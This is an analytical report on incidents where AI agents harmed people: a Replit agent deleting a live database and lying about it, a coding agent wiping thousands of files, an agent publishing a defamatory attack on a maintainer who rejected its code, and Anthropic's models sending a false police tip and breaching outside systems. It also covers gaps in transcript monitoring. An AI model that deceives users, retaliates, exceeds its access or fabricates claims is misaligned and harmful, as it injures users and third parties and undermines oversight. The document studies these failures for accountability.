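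People need to know the limits of undo functions before an accident. A rollback also discards good work done since the last saved state. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for reversing agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. Undo functions also change over time. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback doesn't change databases by default, and users restore a live database through a separate procedure. If an agent told Lemkin today that an ordinary rollback wouldn't restore his live database, it would be right, but he could still restore it through that procedure.

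### "I will never trust Replit again"

Lemkin made this vow on July 18, while he believed his data was gone. The next day, after the rollback had worked, he wrote, "I'm still processing all this," according to 80 Level. By then he was already using Replit again. When Masad announced the fixes, Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!"

By late 2025, SaaStr had built more than ten live apps with Replit, and people had used them over 750,000 times (SaaStr, 2025). Lemkin now called the agent "part of my team." He still used "Replie," the nickname he had given it in July because it lied, but now as a joke about a colleague.

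A survey of Lemkin's trust on July 18 would have predicted his later reliance very poorly, partly because he was angry and misinformed about the damage at the time. He also had practical reasons to stay, since he enjoyed the service and had spent more than 100 hours learning it. His case fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance well.

His trust also seems to have become more specific. He kept giving the agent software to build, but he told Fortune (2025) that all AIs "lie" and that if the same thing happened again, he would challenge what the agent told him about the database. He also warned that people should be completely sure which data an agent can touch. Relying on an agent's work while checking its statements about that work is close to calibrated trust, and much more useful than his enthusiasm of July 17 or his vow of July 18.

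It is harder to tell how much Replit's repairs contributed. By late 2025 the agent was on its third version, and Lemkin credited its much better memory of his projects for the change in how they worked together. He published this praise on the blog of a company that promotes its own use of AI, after giving a talk at Replit. He also had a large enough audience that Replit's chief executive replied within days. An ordinary customer who reported the same deletion to a help desk might have waited much longer for a fix, or left without telling anyone.

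6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the deletion at PocketOS didn't change Crane's overall view of AI either. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the data from backups stored elsewhere and now delays the deletion of backups so that an agent can't remove everything at once. Because Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, their cases are weak evidence of how people react to permanent loss.

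### The eleventh task

In September 2026, a developer called Craig had a similar experience to Yue's, but his agent reported the problem much better. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analyzing stock option prices. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told it to work on copies and leave his original files alone. Ten tasks went well. The eleventh required the agent to rebuild a test area containing 614 folders that were actually pointers to his working files. The agent followed the pointers while clearing up and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. As with the test inbox, the earlier successes apparently hadn't included the condition that caused the failure. But this agent told Craig to stop and read its message because it had broken something. This was more useful than a confession of panic because it warned him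 before he did any more work on the damaged files.

The agent had also damaged Craig's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files so that programmers can undo mistakes. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier in November 2026, when Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude apologized for its "carelessness" and that the files were recovered through Dropbox, an online storage service. Backups can reliably repair this kind of damage only if the agent can't delete them too.

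## An AI agent that attacked a volunteer who rejected its code

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article accusing an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, of prejudice and insecurity because he had rejected its code. Unlike Lemkin and Yue, who had chosen their agents and could stop using them, Shambaugh hadn't chosen this one, couldn't switch it off and didn't know who had set it up.

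In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts with that title, Shambaugh (2026) describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free software for drawing charts in the Python programming language, which people download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review the changes that outsiders propose on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They had recently received a surge of poor contributions made with AI tools, so matplotlib required a human who understood the change to take responsibility for any new code.

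### A task kept for beginners

On February 10, the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, proposed replacing one command with a faster one. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a saved copy of the proposal, lists speed gains of 24 and 36 percent, or about 7 to 9 millionths of a second each time the command runs.

Shambaugh had already found this improvement. In his second post, he explains that he spent longer describing and measuring it than the change itself would have taken. He had left it undone so that a beginner could learn by contributing it, and he thought the effort he had put in was wasted on an AI agent. He closed the proposal because the agent's website identified it as an AI.

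*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), a short note on Shambaugh's post, reports that the agent replied with a link to its article, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider internet for personal information, and it presented some invented details as fact. It claimed that the proposal had made him wonder, "If an AI can do this, what's my value?", though he was the one who had worked out the solution. In a follow-up post, the agent listed lessons it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

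Shambaugh answered politely on GitHub. He explained the policy, said such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, and held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. He wrote the reply mostly for future agents that might read the page. The agent apologized on February 11 but kept proposing changes to other projects. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that the maintainers locked the discussion after it went viral. They also decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

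### How far a person directed it

A reader showed Shambaugh how to analyze the agent's activity on GitHub. In his third post, Shambaugh reports that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article 8 hours in. The proposal and the apology also came during those 59 hours.

Somebody could have ordered the article with a single message, even though nobody could have typed everything the agent did in those 59 hours. Shambaugh accepted this in a March interview, quoted in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026). He said that the article took only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

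The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes in his fourth post. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog often so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent told them about a comment on its code, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went online.

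Shambaugh then estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the article, and a 5 percent chance that a human had written it while pretending to be an AI.

These are personal estimates, and the evidence for them is uneven. Much of the evidence shows that software wrote the article. The agent researched and wrote very quickly, and its style differed from the operator's, which had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. That makes a human impostor unlikely but does little to show who gave the order. On that question, Shambaugh relies more on the operator's word, the agent's comments, and the lack of further attacks. The operator can't be verified, and an agent's account of its own motives is unreliable, as the cases of deleted data showed. In one comment, this agent wrote both that its operator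 had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

Others were less sure that the agent had acted on its own. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media wrote in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that there was no way to know. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

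Whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the attack matters for prevention. If the agent acted alone, requiring a person's approval before it published anything would probably have stopped the article, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it. Shambaugh thinks the answer changes little for the rest of us, and for future victims he is right, because targeted harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way.

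### A well-prepared target

Shambaugh wrote at the time that he could handle a blog post and that watching AI agents get angry was "funny, almost endearing." But he also wrote that "the appropriate emotional response is terror." He seems to have meant terror at what such agents could do to other people, because he told Weiss that he had never been afraid himself. He was bothered by the possibility that readers might believe the article and by the wider consequences of such attacks.

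The attack still took up much of his time, even though he wasn't afraid of the agent. He spent hours that day drafting his reply. In an online discussion after the operator came forward, he wrote that the situation had completely upended his life, though he didn't expect lasting damage. Nobody measured his distress, and he was also writing to warn the public, so his posts are an incomplete record of how he felt.

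Shambaugh had reason to worry about his reputation. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its article instead of to his account or the full discussion. He also wondered whether a chatbot reviewing his application for a future employer might find the article and report that he was a "prejudiced hypocrite", whereas a person would probably ask him about it.

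Shambaugh believes preparation protected him. He had experimented with coding agents and knew what OpenClaw could do. He had removed his personal information from data brokers' websites and frozen his credit reports, and he had time to publish a rebuttal before the agent's version spread. He wrote that the next thousand people this happens to won't be ready.

He was also lucky that the agent identified itself as an AI, because he could tell that the 1,100-word rant didn't come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically. Someone who received the same abuse from an unlabeled account would have to consider that possibility, and perhaps call the police.

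The volunteer told Weiss that he was more excited about maintaining matplotlib than before the attack, and that AI was good for routine code if an expert guided it. He seems to distrust only agents that nobody supervises, which is close to calibrated trust.

### Quotations he never wrote

On February 13, the technology magazine Ars Technica published a story about the attack that included quotations Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that an AI tool had failed to open his blog, which blocks such tools, and had made up plausible quotations instead.

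The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). He said he was working in bed with COVID and a fever when he asked an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and used it without checking it against the original.

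Ars Technica retracted the story. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards", and 404 Media reports that the magazine also apologized to Shambaugh. Edwards publicly accepted the blame and said his co-author was not at fault. Ars later fired him and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI. The AI Incident Database's record of the case (2026) includes a newsroom AI policy from the magazine.

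Shambaugh saw this as accountability working. Ars had a reputation to lose, and the more than 1,300 people who commented on its statement knew whom to blame and why. The agent, by contrast, was "untraceable, unaccountable", and anyone could edit or copy it.

But Ars's repair was imperfect too. It removed the whole story and at first said only that the story didn't meet its standards. This led some readers to doubt that the attack had happened, so Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the text and state why it had retracted the story. The correction also depended on Shambaugh noticing the false quotations and having an audience when he complained.

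### An apology, a statement and a shutdown

Most of the repairs described so far were meant to help people keep working with a machine, but Shambaugh had never relied on this agent. He needed the article's readers to learn that it was wrong, and some assurance that the agent wouldn't attack anyone again.

| Repair | What it admitted | What it left undone | Who could be held to it |
|---|---|---|---|
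| Agent's apology | Its response was "personal and unfair" | The article stayed online | Nobody, since its operator was unknown |
| Operator's statement | Very little supervision | No reason for letting the agent run for six more days | An anonymous person |
| Agent's shutdown | Nothing | The operator could start another agent | The same anonymous person |

Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves the agent's apology, which begins, "I crossed a line." The agent acknowledged that maintainers have good reasons for their rules and that it should have asked for clarification. It promised to read projects' policies before contributing and to keep its responses "focused on the work, not the people."

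In this apology, the agent accepts blame, says what went wrong and promises to do better, all of which worked in the robot experiments. But it doesn't withdraw any particular claim, so a reader could accept that the article was unkind and still believe that Shambaugh was an insecure hypocrite. The apology also closely resembles Shambaugh's reply on GitHub, where he had told the agent to ask for clarification and follow the project's code of conduct. The person wronged seems to have supplied much of the content, as with the confession of Lemkin's agent.

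The agent apparently kept its promise not to attack people, but it ran for only about another week. Like Yue's agent, it could carry a promise into later sessions only by saving it in a file. Its operator also switched between models from several companies.

The agent's apology also took the place of one from its operator, the person responsible. The operator had told the agent to answer comments itself. When it reported the angry reactions, the operator wrote only, "you should act more professional". Shambaugh had no way to know about this remark, which may have prompted the apology.

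The operator eventually apologized too. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The "if" is hard to excuse, because Shambaugh had already described the harm in three public posts. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment", but Shambaugh had never agreed to take part. The operator had also protected their own personal data by giving the agent a separate virtual machine and separate accounts, while leaving it free to write about anyone else.

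The most useful part of the statement was SOUL.md, the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the instruction was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and no instruction to harm anyone.

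The file is more useful than either apology because other operators can check their own agents for instructions like these. But it doesn't show which lines led to the attack. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. The agent had published a copy that matched except for the last few lines, which it lacked, but the same person could have controlled both versions. Rerunning the episode with and without particular lines might help, but researchers would need to know which model wrote the article. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists both the model and the operator as unidentified.

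Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon went quiet. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. The agent had written in a comment that an operator could do little to correct it beyond adding a note to its instructions. The shutdown shows this was wrong, and the operator could have shut the agent down on the day of the attack.

Weiss asked whether telling the agent to be less of a jerk would have been enough. Shambaugh answered that an agent with a different core personality would be "a completely different entity", so changing it that way would be no different from shutting it down and starting another. If so, a rewritten agent has to earn trust from scratch, as it would if the vendor had replaced its underlying model.

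### Naming the owner

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identified, make operators liable for what their agents do, and let people trace an agent to its owner. Platforms would have to enforce these rules. In a personal blog post about the case, Jonas describes an "Accountability Gap" in which people can launch powerful autonomous systems and then disown the consequences.

If an agent is labeled, the target of its attack can know that a machine wrote it, which reassured Shambaugh, but the target also needs the owner's name to know who can take the article down. Shambaugh's attacker was labeled, but its owner wasn't named, so Shambaugh could only publish an appeal and hope that the owner read it. An employee attacked by a company's own agent could at least complain to the company, though a later case shows that such complaints can take a long time to reach the right people.

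Tracing the operator through the courts would have been slow. Shambaugh told Weiss that he would have had to subpoena GitHub for an email address and then subpoena Google to learn whose it was. Even then, he might not have had a case. He had called the article defamatory in February, but by March he thought it wasn't libelous, because its false claims hadn't materially damaged him. So knowing the owner would have helped him mainly by letting him ask for a quick correction.

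The main objection to naming owners publicly is that angry strangers could harass them for something their software did. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he didn't think "a witch hunt" would be productive. He had also invited the operator to contact him anonymously and prove ownership by posting a unique code from one of the agent's accounts.

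A platform could similarly verify who controls an agent, pass complaints to that person and reveal the name only when a court ordered it. This would protect hobbyists and programmers who work under pseudonyms. But it would also shield careless operators from the kind of public pressure that Shambaugh credits with making Ars correct its error, and the courts may be too slow to replace that pressure. A reasonable compromise would be to name only operators who ignore a verified complaint for a few days, although platforms would then have to judge which complaints were valid.

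Any such rule would be hard to enforce. OpenClaw is free software that runs on people's own computers and can use models that anyone can download, so no company can switch off every copy. An operator who wanted to avoid registration could let the agent pose as a human, which platforms will find harder to detect as agents' writing improves. Registration would work best on careless but law-abiding people, and this operator may well be one of them.

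Software projects can more easily control what they accept. NumPy's *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting code on their own and requires a human to check and submit it. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bans contributions by agents and gives maintainers a standard reply for when someone breaks its rules. silx's *Policy on generative AI* forbids AI on tasks marked as easy, for the same reason that Shambaugh kept his task for beginners. SunPy asks contributors to say how they used AI and how they checked the result. In late February, a developer proposed that NuttX, an operating system project, adopt matplotlib's policy word for word. GitHub has acknowledged that the flood of poor AI contributions is a serious problem and announced plans to help maintainers.

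Maintainers were already struggling with AI contributions before the attack, so it doesn't explain all of this. Such rules save them time, and a standard reply may make a rejection feel less personal to a human contributor. But the rules don't protect maintainers from retaliation. Matplotlib already had such a rule in February, and the agent attacked Shambaugh for applying it.

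## Managers who check the work of an "AI employee"

Matplotlib's rule required a human to take responsibility for any AI-written code. Some companies blur this responsibility by giving an agent a name, a job title and a place on the organization chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes how carefully managers check an agent's work, and found no significant effect overall. But among managers whose companies list AI agents on their charts, those who believed an "AI employee" had drafted the documents they were checking found fewer errors, asked for further review more often and held themselves less responsible.

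Emma Wiles works at Boston University, and her three co-authors were at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They wrote a draft in March 2026 and published a later version in July. The detailed figures below come from the draft, but the main results have hardly changed since.

### ALEX-3 and Alex

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23 percent said their company listed AI agents on an organization or workflow chart, and 31 percent said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

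An AI employee in this sense often uses the same technology as an AI tool but differs in its official role. Wiles and colleagues give the example of a finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and recommends whether to pay them, but a human manager must approve each payment. The experiment tested this last step, in which a person approves what an agent has prepared.

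About a week after the survey, the managers received five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. The second group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third group read that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents were the same in all three groups. The final analysis included 813 managers.

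The descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use, as well as in job title. Managers in the first group had only "recently started using" their tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3's work less closely because they assumed any serious problems would have shown by then. But Alex had also been there for six months, and managers didn't check Alex's work less well than the tool's, so length of service is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

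### Fewer errors found, in some companies

The table shows how the results changed when managers read "AI employee" instead of "AI tool". The second column gives the baseline for managers whose companies list agents on their org charts.

| Measure | "AI tool" average, agents on chart | Change, all managers | Change, no agents on chart | Change, agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
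| Planted errors caught | 37% | 0 points | +2 points | −7 points |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 50% | +3 points | −3 points | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −2 points | +1 point | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +3 points | +2 points | +8 points |

F1 combines recall, the share of planted errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of flagged passages that really were errors:

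F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, of which 7 are errors. Her precision is 0.70, her recall is 0.35 and her F1 is 0.47. She could catch every error by flagging every line, but her precision would fall sharply.

Press reports and summaries give different figures for the drop in error detection, partly because there are two measures. The F1 score fell by 0.07 from 0.44, or 16 percent, which is the figure *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports from the July version of the paper. The share of errors caught fell by 7 points from 37 percent, or about 19 percent. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, gives "18% fewer errors", which is probably the second measure from a slightly different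 analysis. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper, gives 17 percent.

These differences matter much less than which managers the figure applies to. BCG's summary of the *Harvard Business Review* article attributes the 18 percent drop to "managers", without saying that it appeared only in companies with agents on their org charts. In the full sample, the label made almost no difference to how many errors managers caught.

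### How strong the subgroup result is

If about 23 percent of the 813 managers came from companies with agents on their org charts, only around 60 managers from those companies saw each label. Heil points out that the researchers had registered a different main subgroup comparison in advance. Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find an effect in some group by chance.

The draft's estimates are imprecise. The label's effect on F1 was 8 points worse in companies with agents on their charts than in other companies (95 percent confidence interval about 1 to 16). For requests for further review, the difference was 25 points (about 8 to 42). The corresponding differences in responsibility were significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence is therefore strongest for the increase in requests for review and weakest for the shift in responsibility, which is central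 to the researchers' explanation.

The researchers also didn't randomly assign companies to put agents on their charts, and the companies that did tended to be larger and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry could account for the result, and none of them produced the same pattern. The draft has no such check for seniority, although 43 percent of the managers in companies with agents on their charts were below director level, compared with 30 percent elsewhere. Junior managers may be more used to sending documents to their superiors.

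The result gives companies a good reason to test their own staff before adding an agent to the org chart. They could plant errors in a few routine documents, vary the stated author and count how many errors reviewers catch. Asking reviewers how carefully they check would be less useful. In the survey, managers at companies with agents on their org charts were more likely to say they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly (66 percent versus 59 percent), but in the experiment they caught slightly fewer errors than other managers, even when the label was "AI tool".

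### "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

Wiles and colleagues think the label changes whose work managers feel they are checking. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool regards the draft as her own and expects to answer for it. If an employee drafted it, she is supervising somebody else's work, and any mistake seems to be the employee's. Wiles told Dunham that people blame themselves for an error in a spreadsheet, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe the mistake was Steve's.

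One manager the researchers interviewed works at a company with an agent called Kevin. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, people there respond to errors with "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" This is a poor first question because Kevin's explanation may be invented, as with the agents that deleted data. Asking who gave Kevin the job and who approved the result would lead to people who could change something.

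When a human employee is to blame for an error, the company can train the person, move them or withhold a bonus, but blaming Kevin has no such consequences. Another manager told the researchers that nobody would give an AI a bad performance review, but that an error is still "not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Managers feel that the AI is responsible, but the company can only hold people responsible, a mismatch that Wiles and colleagues call an accountability wedge.

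The results for Alex partly support this explanation. If managers relaxed whenever a subordinate had written the draft, they should have caught fewer errors in Alex's documents too, but they did not. The increase in requests for review also counts against the idea that managers simply trusted ALEX-3's work more, since people who trust a document have less reason to ask for a second opinion.

But the researchers didn't directly test whether managers checked badly because they thought the AI was responsible. Managers divided up responsibility only after reviewing, so some may have checked badly for another reason and then blamed the AI.

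Other research seems to find the opposite. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. The studies described harmful mistakes by a two-member team at a bank, such as discrimination against loan applicants, without making clear which member was at fault. Participants held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they had to imagine being the human member themselves. The researchers attribute this to participants' belief that the AI had less freedom to choose its actions.

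The two sets of results are compatible. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the managers' experiment mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool. People may blame an AI less than they would blame a person, but more once it has a name and a job. If blame depends on perceived autonomy, anything that makes an agent seem more independent should shift some blame from its human colleagues to the agent. Nobody has tested this prediction with names or job titles.

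### Asking someone else to check

Wiles told Dunham that managers who asked for further review were "kicking it down the road". Heil quotes the researchers as calling this a "hot potato" effect. Asking for review also records that the manager did not sign off alone, which may protect her if someone finds an error later.

In the experiment, though, asking for further review was often sensible. When asking carried no penalty, 98 percent of the managers with the "AI tool" label in companies without agents on their charts did so. The researchers then added stakes, so that managers who asked for review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Managers caught only about 41 percent on average, so asking was probably the better choice for most of them.

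In companies with agents on their organization charts, the "AI employee" label made managers better at judging whether someone else needed to review the documents, even though they reviewed the documents less well themselves. The share who asked for further review after doing badly, or declined it after doing well, rose by about 17 percentage points.

The extra requests for review may make up for the weaker checking, depending on how many errors the second reviewer catches, but the experiment ended before anyone did a second review. For a rough estimate from the draft's figures, suppose there are 100 errors and a second reviewer catches 37 percent of those that remain. With the "AI tool" label, the first manager catches 37 and asks for a second review half the time, which catches about 12 more, for a total of 49. With the "AI employee" label, the first manager catches 30 and asks for a second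 review 72 percent of the time, which catches about 19 more. The total is again 49, but reaching it requires 22 more second reviews per hundred first reviews.

If the second reviewer is also less careful with an AI employee's work and catches only 30 percent of the errors, the total falls to 45. If asking for review is free and everyone asks regardless of the label, the AI employee label no longer produces extra requests to make up for less careful checking. With a second reviewer who catches 37 percent, the totals would then be 60 for the tool and 56 for the AI employee. These estimates assume that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. That is optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

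Kropp told Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, that shifting responsibility creates work for someone else in the organization. Like the porters who had to slow down for the hospital's robots, that colleague may never have chosen to work with the agent.

### Job security, identity and trust

In a statement for BCG's institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues say they found in a randomized experiment that treating AI as an employee can "erode professional identity and trust." Rogelberg reports that participants in the AI employee group were 7 percent more worried that AI would replace them and had 10 percent less trust in how their workplace would use it.

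The March draft doesn't support these claims about the label's effects. About one in five managers worried about their job security, whether they had read "AI tool" or "AI employee". Managers answered the questions about professional identity and trust in the earlier survey, before they read about ALEX-3. In that survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee were more worried about their jobs and had less trust in how the company would use AI. But leaders who talk this way may also be more likely to plan to replace staff, so the survey can't show whether the wording itself caused the worry and distrust.

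The experiment is also weak evidence that the label is harmless. Managers spent 20 minutes with an imaginary colleague that posed no threat to their jobs, whereas an employee may see a real agent beside her own name on the org chart every week. One manager told the researchers that a company wanting people to feel easily replaceable should "put AI on the org chart." In 2024 the software company Lattice, which had earlier laid off 15 percent of its staff, announced that it would onboard and manage AI "employees" like human ones. It withdrew part of the plan after people objected.

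### The case for treating agents like employees

According to Kropp and colleagues, leaders hope that giving AI a human-like role will make it feel less foreign to staff or impress investors. Fuller (2026) offers a better argument in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*. He recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations, while humans stay responsible for oversight. He argues that this reduces confusion and builds trust. Writing a job description for an agent at least requires a company to decide what the agent may do.

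The managers' experiment offers some support. The "AI employee" label raised the share of managers who felt comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58 percent. Kropp and colleagues count it against the label that managers didn't become more willing to adopt AI, but 89 percent of those who read "AI tool" were already willing, so the share had little room to rise. A more skeptical workforce might respond differently. A friendly persona made some of Team Agent's colleagues more patient and others more wary.

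Qadri and colleagues argue that calling an agent a "tool" suggests a person starts each action and sets its limits, which isn't true of an agent that acts unprompted. But the word reminds people that the decision is theirs. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers described language models as tools when they wanted to keep control over the result. One software engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

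A company could follow Fuller's advice without giving its agent a human name or a place among a manager's direct reports. It could give its invoice agent a written role, limits and regular evaluations, call it "invoice agent", and list it under the person who runs it. This may keep most of the benefits, but the experiment can't show whether it would avoid the weaker checking, because ALEX-3 had the name, title, reporting line and place on the chart all at once.

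BCG advises companies on introducing AI, so it has a commercial interest in this debate. Kropp and colleagues call low adoption the key obstacle to AI's "enormous value creation promise" and recommend that companies redesign their workflows, a service that consultants sell. This interest gives the firm a reason to publicize a striking figure without its qualifications. It doesn't obviously favor one result over another, since the study warns against a practice that some of BCG's clients may have adopted. The draft itself plainly reports that there was no average effect.

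### Who should apologize

If a name and a job title lead people to blame the agent, a first-person apology may do the same. When Kevin writes, "I'm sorry, I used last year's figures," it takes the blame, and the manager who approved the budget can blame it too. The apology may restore her trust in Kevin and make her less inclined to check its next budget. None of these studies tested apologies by an AI employee, so this is an inference.

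The inference could be wrong. The label affected managers before they had found any errors, while managers who receive an apology learn that the agent makes mistakes, which might make them more careful. People might also ignore the wording, as most managers in the experiment seem to have ignored the label. Researchers could test this by letting managers discover a serious error in ALEX-3's work. ALEX-3 would apologize to one group, and the human responsible for it would explain the same error to another. Researchers would then compare how many errors each group caught in the next batch of documents.

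Until somebody runs this experiment, an operator can easily avoid the risk by having a person take responsibility for the error. The message could say what went wrong, list the affected documents and name the person correcting them. The agent can still report a problem immediately, as Craig's coding agent did when it deleted his files, but it doesn't need to accept the blame.

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for what it does, and the draft adds minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. The experiment tested neither recommendation. An owner could make things worse by giving the reviewing manager one more person to pass the document to, so the company should also say what the reviewer has to answer for. Owners need the power to change or stop the agent. Otherwise they will be in the same position as the bank employees described earlier, who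 had to explain loan decisions they hadn't made.

Clear responsibility also doesn't guarantee a good check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and looked at the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although how often they found the defects varied a great deal. Besides requiring a review, a review standard should therefore specify what the reviewer has to see before signing, such as last year's budget next to this year's.

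## Late reports of what an AI company's agents had done

On July 18, 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. For the next ten weeks, nobody at the company or the police department knew. Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites.

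### Who could have noticed

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. One page described a real killing and had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

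| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip, which goes to spam | 0 |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports three cases of Claude models getting into outside systems | 12 |
| September 9 | Anthropic reports a fourth case and a much wider search of its records | 53 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds the tip | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
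| October 9 | Anthropic tells the public | 83 |

According to Anthropic's report, the company told the police on October 8. The police department says it was told on October 7, and Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that they met the following day, which may explain the difference.

The police described the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip as "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. Anthropic says it told the department as soon as its technical review was complete, but a short warning on September 28 wouldn't have needed a complete review. The police only needed to know that their records contained a false tip and where to find it.

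The Philadelphia police had little chance of noticing the tip themselves. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the tip was in the website's records, but its notification email went to spam. Lemkin, Yue and Shambaugh all saw what the agents had done to them within hours or days, but in Philadelphia only the company's own logs showed that a machine had written the tip.

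Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. The scan found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case from January. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

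Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found no other case "of similar or worse severity." It may not have covered the July run, or may have passed over the tip because a false statement on a web form is less serious than a break-in. The company had also built a classifier, a program that sorts behavior into types, to block models in real time when they tried to escape a test or unexpectedly got internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). But the model that wrote the tip wasn't escaping anything, because its task was to use the web.

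The METR episode is a good argument for outside review, because Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing transcripts for someone else to read. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, called the October disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### What the disclosure explained

In its account of the tip, Anthropic named the model, described its task and instructions, and quoted what it wrote. After Anthropic told the police about the tip, they found it in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

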